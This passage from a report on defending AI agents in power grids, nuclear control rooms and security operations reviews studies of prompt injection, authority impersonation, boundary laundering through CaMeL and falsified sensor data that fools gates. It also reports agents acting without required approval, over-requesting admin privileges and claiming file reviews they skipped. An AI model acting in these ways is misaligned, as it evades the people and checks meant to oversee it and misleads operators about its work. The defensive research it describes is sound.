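| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | not tested | 12.1% |
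| Qwen3.5 35B | not tested | 11.4% |

Haiku did worse than GPT against new attacks, but recorded attacks succeeded least often against it. Recorded attacks succeeded in 13 to 18 of 149 sessions for each of the four models, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance. These attacks can't adapt to what the agents do, so the rates of 9% to 12% probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. But all four models are small or fairly old, and stronger ones might resist better.

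Impersonating someone in authority worked best, succeeding in 37.8% of the sessions where it was tried against GPT and 54.2% of those against Haiku. This fits the log experiments, where false claims of approval fooled models that ignored blunt commands. Almost all the successful attacks took three messages or fewer.

### Safeguards that depend on the model

Lee and colleagues also tested ten optional guardrails, such as requiring two agents to agree on a high-risk action or to cite a procedure for it. Turning on all ten cut the attacker's success rate against GPT from 27.1% to 20.2%. The rate against Haiku was 36.4% without the guardrails and 38.5% with them.

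The safety adviser's effect differed even more between the models. During normal plant operation with all the guardrails on, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate against GPT from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised it against Haiku from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, Haiku's adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT's adviser vetoed.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can help one model and hurt another, but the evidence for harm is weak. The rate against GPT fell from 15 of 72 sessions to one, which is very unlikely to be chance. The rate against Haiku rose only from 24 of 72 sessions to 31, which could be chance. The safer conclusion is that a safeguard that works well with one model may do nothing for another, so a plant would have to test the combination of model and safeguard it plans to use.

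### A gate that calculates the consequences

A deterministic gate avoids this problem because it is ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built one for AI agents that propose changes to a power grid. The agents have no direct access to the equipment, so every action has to go through the gate.

1. The agent chooses an action from a short list: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut some customers' supply or do nothing.
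2. The gate checks that the equipment exists and that the numbers are in the permitted range.
3. It applies the action to a digital model of the grid and calculates how much power each line would then carry.
4. It checks that the grid would stay connected, that no line or generator would exceed its limit, and that the supply cuts would stay within set amounts.
5. If the action passes, the gate releases it. Otherwise it refuses, lists the limits the action would break and alerts a human.

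For step 3 the gate uses a simplified description of the grid called DC power flow:

$$p = A^{\mathsf T} B A\,\theta, \qquad f = B A\,\theta.$$

Here $p$ is the net power entering the grid at each junction, and $f$ is the power flowing along each line. $A$ records which junctions each line connects, and $B$ records how easily power flows along each line. Given $p$, the gate solves the first equation for the voltage angles $\theta$, then uses them in the second equation to find $f$.

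Suppose two identical lines run in parallel, each carrying 60 megawatts with a limit of 100. If an agent asks to disconnect one, the gate calculates that the other would have to carry 120 megawatts and blocks the request. It does so whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard model grid with 14 junctions and 20 lines. A random generator, used in place of a language model, proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 simulated attacks. A check of the commands' format let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through. But Rafy decided which actions were unsafe using the same grid model and data as the gate, so this result shows only that the gate follows its own rules.

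In the more informative test, the true grid differed from the gate's model. When measurements of demand were wrong by up to 20%, the gate approved 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less than recorded, it approved 30.1%. In the two-line example, if each line had a false reading of 45 megawatts, the gate would calculate a load of 90 megawatts on the remaining line and allow the action, although the real load would be 120 megawatts.

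A gate also can't catch dangers that its model leaves out. TwinGridShield doesn't check voltage, and it evaluates one action at a time, so it could miss a series of steps that are acceptable individually but harmful together.

*SiLR* (2026) reports that none of 60 attacks got past a similar checker, even when the attacker added false reports of normal readings to everything the agent saw. The checker identified the grid's problems directly from the simulator, so the false reports never reached it. A real control room must instead rely on measurements that may be wrong.

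Gates can enforce rules about procedure as well as physics. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant around a model of the Greek transmission grid. Their gate allows only listed tools, limits the number of steps, requires an operator's approval for certain actions and lets the assistant report only numbers that come from the grid software. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. Without the gate, one of the models went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The actions were simulations and forecasts, so a failure wouldn't have switched any equipment.

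This gate guarantees where a number came from, but not that the number answers the question. In 11 of 310 routine runs in the main test, the assistant used the wrong data source or the wrong date, time or number of records. In one run, it reported forecast generation when the operator had asked for forecast demand.

### When the agent and the gate read the same false data

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when an attacker falsifies measurements used by both an agent and the gate that approves or refuses its requests. The test simulates a local distribution grid with many solar power systems. Solar generation raises the voltage nearby, so the grid operator limits how much power each system may export. The agent asks to raise these limits, and the gate must refuse if any voltage would exceed 1.05 times its nominal value.

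The operator can't measure the voltage everywhere, so software estimates it from a few grid sensors, demand forecasts, and reports that the solar systems send through their manufacturers' cloud services. In the main test, the attacker controls all the solar reports.

Grid operators have long used a bad-data test to find measurements that disagree with the overall estimate. It works poorly here because there are few other measurements near each solar installation, so the estimate largely follows whatever the installation reports. If an attacker changes a report by an amount $a$, the estimate of that quantity moves by $\ell a$, leaving a disagreement of only $(1-\ell)a$ for the test to detect. For a typical solar power report, $1-\ell$ was 0.010, so a false change of 100 kilowatts left a disagreement of one kilowatt.

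Xia used a standard test grid with 123 junctions, added 26 solar systems and generated 1,654 requests deliberately close to the voltage limit. Neither the agent nor the gate had access to the grid's true state. A gate with a detailed grid model and a bad-data test approved 3% of unsafe requests under normal conditions and 95% under attack.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
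|---|---|---|
| Grid model and bad-data test | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a voltage limit 0.5% stricter | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a voltage limit 1% stricter | 22% | 100% |
| The same, plus a second reading from the solar systems | 94% | 3% |
| Xia's gate, with independent meter readings | 3.1% | 22% |

A stricter limit blocked many safe requests, and the attacker could still aim just below it. A second reading from the solar systems was almost useless because the attacker falsified it too.

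Xia's gate adds readings from four points with customers' smart meters, which reach the operator through a separate channel. At each point it takes the measured voltage $y$, adds the rise $\Delta v$ that the grid model predicts from the requested change, and requires

$$y + \Delta v \le 1.05.$$

Suppose the true voltage is 1.042, the attacker has changed the estimate to 1.034, and the request would add 0.012. The ordinary gate calculates a new voltage of 1.046 and approves the request, but the meter-based check calculates 1.054 and rejects it. If a request passes this check, the gate applies a quarter or half of the change and compares the actual rise with the predicted one before allowing the rest.

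False refusals are more frequent in the table than they would be in everyday use, because every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. The meter-based check almost never refused safe requests farther from the limit.

How the gate uses the meter readings also matters. When Xia gave the same four readings to the software that estimates voltages, the resulting gate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check at a similar rate of false refusals. The software combined the honest readings with the false reports, so the honest readings typically corrected only about a sixth of the error at the metered points.

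Xia had overlooked that the new gate still relied on the solar reports, because it used each system's reported output to predict the voltage rise. An attacker could make the gate predict almost no rise by reporting that a system was already near its maximum, and this got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia fixed the flaw by starting the calculation from the export limits the operator had set. Attacks designed against the corrected gate still got 20% through. A utility should probably plan around that figure rather than 3.1%, since a serious attacker may study the gate.

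Errors in the utility's own records can also lead to unsafe approvals, even without an attacker. Power reaches customers on three separate conductors called phases, and records sometimes list a solar system on the wrong one. With such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's gate approved 12%. The meters helped less here because the same records list each meter's phase.

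### What the agents did with independent evidence

The 95% figure is the gate's approval rate for unsafe requests, whoever submits them. An AI agent might notice the danger and not request the change. Xia tested this possibility with Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, all of which could read the smart meters themselves.

Without any gate, the agents checked the meters in 89% to 100% of runs. They caused no voltage violations in 174 unsafe cases with falsified solar reports, and did much better than the ordinary gate would have. But a planted note that verification was unnecessary led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Wrong phase records led to five violations in 69 unsafe cases.

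Applying Xia's gate to the agents' decisions removed seven violations and added none. In a later test with Haiku and Sonnet, the agents received the gate as an optional tool and used it in at least 93% of runs. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from requests the gate had wrongly approved.

In safe cases without an attack, the agents' caution led them to allow only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power that the operator could have accepted. A simple script that took the estimate as correct and relied on Xia's gate allowed 96%. All three models come from one company, and the attackers in these runs didn't adapt to the agents' checks, so other agents or attackers could produce different results.

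### How much a second checker adds

A gate that checks an agent's actions against the same false measurements the agent used can fail along with it. Automatic approval of coding agents' commands is open to the same common-mode failure. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad actions, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when a shared false measurement makes them miss the same actions.

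Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share $p$ of bad actions and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 means that both miss 5.5%.

Adding more checkers doesn't remove a weakness they all share. Suppose a shared measurement is false for 5% of bad actions, so every checker misses those. Each checker also independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, for a total of 10%. Two checkers together would miss 5.3% of bad actions, three would miss 5.01%, and no number of them could get below 5%. Adding one checker with its own measurement to the first two could cut the miss rate from 5.3% to about 0.5%, even if that checker missed 10% of bad actions by itself.

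These figures are based on the assumption that false measurements occur by chance. An attacker can instead falsify the measurement for exactly the actions that matter, which is how the approval rate in Xia's test rose from 3% to 95%.

Checkers can also share weaknesses because they run on similar language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes when choosing the better of two texts. They had made the ten judges from five models, with two styles of instruction for each. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.21. For $n$ judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is

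$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

Agreement among all ten was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared to be.

Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The exact numbers may not carry over to operating a grid, which is a different task from choosing between texts.

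The results of the nuclear control-room test were more hopeful. Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 succeeded against at least one of the four models and none succeeded against all four. Lee and colleagues report that the models' failures barely overlapped, and suggest that several different models could each have a veto over risky actions.

However, that is also roughly what chance would produce. If the four models failed independently at the measured rates, about 55 attacks would beat at least one of them, and almost certainly none would beat all four. About nine would beat two or more, and 13 actually did, so the failures may have overlapped slightly more than by chance.

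That still supports using different models, since a second checker should make mistakes independently of the first. But an attacker could write messages that work on several models, and giving every agent a veto would probably also block more legitimate actions. Using different models wouldn't help if they all read the same false measurement. A utility that follows official advice to have agents cross-check each other therefore also needs to know where each agent gets its information.

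### Checking the messages between agents

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) checks the messages agents send each other before anything reaches the grid, whereas TwinGridShield checks only the final action. GridAnchor's simulated system has three agents: a forecasting agent that predicts demand and renewable generation, an estimation agent that estimates voltages, and a dispatch agent that decides how to use batteries and when to limit renewable generation. Only the dispatch agent is a language model, and it is very small.

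GridAnchor compares the agents' claims with each other, with meter readings and with a simple model of the grid. For example, the forecasts for all locations should add up to the power measured at the substation, after allowing for losses. A small neural network turns any mismatches into a score for each claim. If a claim looks wrong, GridAnchor identifies the agent that probably caused the problem, replaces the doubtful values and runs the later agents again. If the final action still looks unsafe, GridAnchor makes the smallest change that should keep voltages within their limits.

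Bahi and Masrur planted errors such as wrong units, swapped locations and outdated values. GridAnchor caught 81% of faulty messages with a 1% false-alarm rate, and identified the agent at fault in 82% of the steps with a planted error. Knowing which agent is at fault can help an operator fix the source of a problem instead of repeatedly blocking its consequences.

In tests over 16 simulated days, the unprotected agents carried out about 38 faulty actions per run. With GridAnchor they carried out none, and all voltages stayed within limits. A filter that adjusted unsafe actions without checking messages also kept all voltages within limits, but discarded 50.0 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 32.7 for GridAnchor.

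Much of the benefit seems to come from the repair steps rather than the new detector. When Bahi and Masrur combined those steps with two older methods of finding errors, voltages were outside their limits only 0.0002% of the time, compared with 0.07% without protection. The experiment also provides little evidence that errors regularly grow as they pass between agents. Of 257 error episodes planted in the forecasting and estimation agents, only three led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from the dispatch agent's own errors, which a gate at the end of the chain could also catch.

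GridAnchor often misses messages that are out of date but consistent with each other. It flagged only 27% of the forecasting agent's own large errors about demand at individual locations, since one location has little effect on the other measurements. It also needs the meters to be roughly accurate. The planted errors were all in the agents' messages, so an attacker who falsified the measurements, as in Xia's test, might mislead GridAnchor too.

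### From simulation to practice

None of the AI systems in these tests controlled a working plant or grid. The nuclear plant is a simplified text simulation, and Lee and colleagues say their results are about how agents coordinate under attack, not reactor physics. Xia studied one grid at separate moments rather than over time. In practice, reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, which may be too slow for an urgent decision. Mylonas and colleagues came closest to a real control room by using historical measurements from the Greek grid, but they have not yet tested whether the assistant helps human operators.

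The simulations could be too pessimistic, because experienced operators might recognise a suspicious request that the simple approval program accepts. They could also be too optimistic, because real grids have faulty sensors and several record errors at once, whereas Xia introduced one kind of error at a time. These studies lack the physical controllers that Booz Allen used when it tested AI as an attacker. Utilities have published little about language-model agents in their own control rooms.

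The US government is building testbeds for such systems before utilities rely on them. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced Mjölnir, where energy companies can upload their AI models and see how well they withstand attacks (*CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). In July, it added Stormbreaker, an extension for language models and AI agents in power systems and other operational technology (OT) (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

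Stormbreaker offers two main kinds of test. In configuration transfer, the user changes one or more parts of the system, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the simulated plant, and measures the effect. In limit discovery, the user makes a task steadily harder until the model fails. The department intends Stormbreaker for utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers and national laboratories, and for studying AI as both a defender and an attacker. The announcement includes no test results.

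Configuration transfer could suit the problem Xia describes, provided Stormbreaker lets users alter the measurements. A utility could falsify the readings that an agent and its gate share, keep everything else the same and count the unsafe actions the gate approves. It could then repeat the test with one independent meter to see how much protection the meter adds.

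## The allied cyber agencies' guidance and the evidence for its safeguards

Official advice on AI agents predates much of the evidence about them. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance for organisations that build, buy or run AI agents. It recommends more than 100 practices but includes no test results, so operators need other sources to find out which ones work.

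The agencies sort the risks into five kinds and give a hypothetical example of each.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The owner sets the system up unsafely | A support agent keeps using an old permission after an attacker takes over one of its add-ons |
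| Behaviour | An agent pursues its task in a harmful way | Someone asks a patching agent to "clean up" the firewall logs too, and it deletes them |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system overloads, then accept invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an outcome | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

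The procurement example has three faults besides a confused deputy with excessive privileges. The design mistake is that the owner reviews the agent's permissions only once, when it goes into service. The structural weakness is that other agents gradually come to trust whatever it approves, and the accountability problem is that the logs make the fraud look legitimate. Narrower access would have limited the damage even with these other faults.

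The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. This fits security operations centres (SOCs) badly, because a triage agent reads logs full of personal and technical details, and closing an alert is low-risk only if the alert was false. But the guidance also sets approval rules for moderate- and high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. The advice probably works best as a default that an organisation needs good reasons to depart from.

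### Advice for plants and for tool connections

CISA and ASD's ACSC had already published stricter advice for operational technology (OT) in December 2025. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because models can invent plausible readings or facts that operators might act on.

The agencies accept some uses of AI in plants. In one example, a model predicts when a generator will fail, and engineers put its recommendations through their usual process for approving changes. The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, so the agencies recommend training them to check its output against other sources, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses.

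NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) covers the standard that connects many agents to their tools. Identity checks are optional under MCP, and many installations have none. A tool can also change after a user approves it, often without the user having to approve it again. In one demonstration, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious tool. The malicious tool's description was harmless at installation, but after the tool's second use it changed to instructions that made the agent leak messages.

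The NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if someone has vetted the tool. Under that rule, Cursor would have had to treat both Seer's analysis and the original error report as untrusted.

### Separate identities and least privilege

In the scheme the agencies recommend, each agent has its own cryptographic key, and a registry lists every agent and what it may do. Each time an agent requests an action, software checks its key and current permissions, so the agent can't keep using a permission that has been withdrawn. Agents get short-lived credentials for sensitive actions and can't raise their own privileges.

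At the water utility, such a registry could let the response agent disconnect office laptops but not the computer where engineers keep the plant's control programs. With separate identities, investigators could also tell which agent gave an order, but not whether the order was right, as the signed messages in the OpenAI incident illustrate.

Least privilege worked in Paul and Nandy's six-agent experiment, but it protects less against attacks that misuse access the agent needs. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules about which tools an agent may use and what inputs it may give them. Progent didn't clearly reduce successful injections, and it cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. *INFUSE* had adapted Progent to control shell commands, so rules written for a narrower job might perform better.

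People also loosen restrictions that slow them down. Anthropic found that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for shell commands. Many of these permissions let Claude run almost anything. Agents can also try to grant more access than a task requires. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check stopped it.

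### Isolation

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate environments, which limits what a compromised agent can reach. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase its traces.

For plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that only send data outwards. A program inside the plant copies measurements to a holding area on the business side, and the agent reads the copy. Because the agent has no connection back into the plant, an attacker who misleads it can make it give bad advice but can't use it to send commands to a pump. But the agent also can't isolate an intruder inside the plant, and one-way transfer doesn't stop false measurements from reaching the agent.

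Organisations can easily protect one boundary and forget another, as OpenAI did with the software service its evaluation agents shared. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* distinguishes five boundaries: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its surroundings. In October 2026, American agencies issued guidance on sandboxes for testing AI models. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

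Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring outside access breaks the isolation. An investigation agent needs some outside access, for instance to look up a suspicious address. The filtering proxy that NSA suggests can let the agent reach one threat-intelligence service and block everything else.

### Keeping untrusted data from steering actions

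ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend filters for prompt injection and a clear ranking of whose instructions take priority, but say that input controls only partly reduce the risk. Research supports their caution. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve defences, most of which had earlier been reported to let almost no attacks through.

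The agencies also recommend fixing in advance which steps an agent may take. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind prototype with separate models for planning and for reading untrusted material, does this strictly. The planning model writes the steps as a short program, so hostile text can corrupt the reading model's answer but can't add a step.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting every agent this way doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

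1. The database agent fetched the records without letting its planning model read them, so its plan didn't change.
2. The orchestrator also treated the records as untrusted, and its plan didn't change either.
3. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

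The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if agents can pass on what they read, then in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof doesn't mean that every request is dangerous.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of sealed values. The receiving agent plans from the instruction alone and uses the values only when it carries out the plan. Software blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs using 949 attack attempts per model.

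| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately prevented nearly all the attacks in this test. About nine of 4,745 attempts succeeded, all through the gap between agents, and an attacker who knew about that gap could target it. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the limited attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity.

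The protection makes agents less useful. In a separate test with 112 professional tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and 0.85 points, so the losses may keep falling as models improve. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simpler defences.

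*INFUSE* found no clear benefit from a CaMeL-style defence, but it tested a version that left out the separate reading model and kept only a check on commands. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full design, though it suggests that a vendor's partial copy of CaMeL may not protect as well as the original.

CaMeL suits some SOC tasks better than others. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), separating the two models doesn't work for tasks in which untrusted data specify the steps. Alert investigation often comes close to this, because what an agent finds in one log determines where it should look next. A planner can prepare several branches in advance, but an attacker's text may influence which one the agent follows. A cover story can also produce a wrong verdict without changing the plan.

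The response agent's job is a better fit. The agent could have one fixed instruction, to isolate the computer named in the case, with the name passed as a sealed value. An attacker could still get the wrong name into the case, so ordinary software would also need to check the name against a list of plant systems.

### Human approval

ASD's ACSC and its partners want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting important records, before an agent carries it out. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

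People are poor at reviewing a long stream of approval requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of them, though this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. In an experiment with paid testers, the company also put one dangerous command into each session. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when they came after 50 or more other requests.

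The same data show that a tired approver adds little to an automatic check. Of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers blocked, the check had missed only six. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so the ones it missed were also harder for people to recognise.

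This was Anthropic's study of its own product, and the testers weren't working on systems they cared about. An engineer responsible for a real plant would probably be more careful. Claude Code's users also pay more attention to some questions than others, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically.

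An approval gate is therefore likely to work better if a person has to approve a few important actions a week rather than every command. The approver also needs to see the original evidence, not just the agent's account of it.

### When attackers don't wait for approval

Even a careful approver takes time. On 30 November 2026, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* warned that attackers were using AI agents to automate stages of their intrusions, including at American critical infrastructure organisations. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The security researcher Florian Roth says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that deciding to take a production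 system offline can take an hour.

Whether to wait for a person depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that an alert is genuine with probability $p$, that waiting would cause extra damage $D$ if it is genuine, and that acting at once would cause disruption $C$ if it isn't. Acting at once is better on average when

$$pD > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

As an invented example, isolating an office laptop by mistake might cost $200, while a delay might let an intruder do $20,000 of damage. Isolating the laptop at once then makes sense if the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. If wrongly isolating a SCADA server would cost $400,000 and a delay during an attack would cost $100,000, the chance would have to be above 80%. An agent's own estimate of that chance is not a safe basis for deciding whether to isolate the server, particularly when an attacker can write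 some of the evidence.

CISA recommends a compromise in which organisations test and approve containment actions in advance and name the people who may carry them out, so that the slow part of the decision is finished before an incident. The alert doesn't discuss letting an agent carry out some of these actions, but this seems reasonable for reversible actions on the business network, such as locking one account. The agent would need an hourly limit on account locks, because an attacker could otherwise shut out staff by triggering false alarms.

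Automatic defence also needs a fallback. In October 2026, cyber agencies from the same five countries warned that attackers can use up an organisation's AI quota so that its own staff and agents can't use the service. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the agencies want infrastructure operators to keep manual procedures ready in case AI becomes unavailable.

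Other measures make defenders less dependent on matching attackers' speed. Roth recommends removing every service, account and connection that people don't need, which leaves fast attackers fewer targets. Help Net Security notes that current attack agents favour speed over stealth and are likely to touch decoys. A decoy that attracts an intruder early gives a human more time to respond.

### Agents that check other agents

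ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. They advise requiring agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well for high-stakes ones. It is most important that the agents' errors be independent when the stakes are moderate, because there may be no human to notice a shared mistake.

Agreement between agents adds little assurance if they tend to make the same mistakes, and the guidance doesn't explain how to test for this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a design in which repeated model runs vote on each step. It assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors, though it also considers what happens if they don't.

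Tests contradict the assumption that copies of a model make errors independently. In 250 games of the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model were all wrong at the same time far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. In a second task, shared errors rarely affected the high-stakes decisions, so the harm depends on which mistakes the copies share.

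Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Coding agents built on many models wrote 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. On 429 of a million test inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

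Ron and colleagues then had every group of three versions decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, it would have fallen below one. Voting was still worthwhile, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents had received. In a SOC, a misleading case file could likewise cause shared failures among the agents that read it.

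*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest other model tested, found about as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may come partly from the second model being more capable rather than from its being different.

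*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) found that adding an AI checker to fixed rules reduced serious errors in simulated radiology work by about three or four percentage points. In a smaller test, replacing the checker with a more capable model did not reduce them further.

Agents may also report checks they didn't do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. In another study it cites, agents flagged an explicit tool error 91% of the time but a plausible wrong value only 59% of the time. An attacker would choose the plausible value. Ordinary software can at least confirm that a checker opened the files it was supposed to check.

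Buying the checker from another company doesn't guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent but use the same model and share its blind spots. It recommends measuring independence for each pair of systems. For example, a utility could plant 200 unsafe requests in a test of two checkers. If each missed 20, about two of those misses would overlap by chance. If 12 overlapped, the second checker would be adding much less than its own score suggests.

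The agencies' separate advice to confirm critical facts against multiple sources has better support from the grid experiments, provided the sources don't all rely on the same data.

### What operators are required to do

None of the three main documents creates a legal duty for infrastructure operators. The OT principles state that following them is voluntary and that existing laws still apply. The May guidance and NSA's sheet also consist of recommendations.

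Later American documents are also advisory. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from CISA, NSA and the US standards institute, NIST. The October guidance on sandboxes is voluntary and addresses AI developers, not utilities. CISA's November alert refers to a binding directive on security updates, but such directives bind federal civilian agencies, so for a utility it is only a useful model.

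Operators' binding duties come mainly from older laws that weren't written for AI agents but still apply when an agent does the work. Larger American power companies must follow cybersecurity standards that cover access to important control systems and changes to them. American drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare emergency plans. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive requires many energy and water companies to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents.

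AI could make some existing rules harder to follow. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that regulators may require a record of how a decision was made, which AI systems can't always provide. They add that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly cover information technology (IT) rather than OT.

A utility can use contracts to bind its suppliers to some of the guidance. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest requiring vendors to disclose any AI in their products, report signs that the AI may give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get all of these terms, but it can ask about them before it buys.
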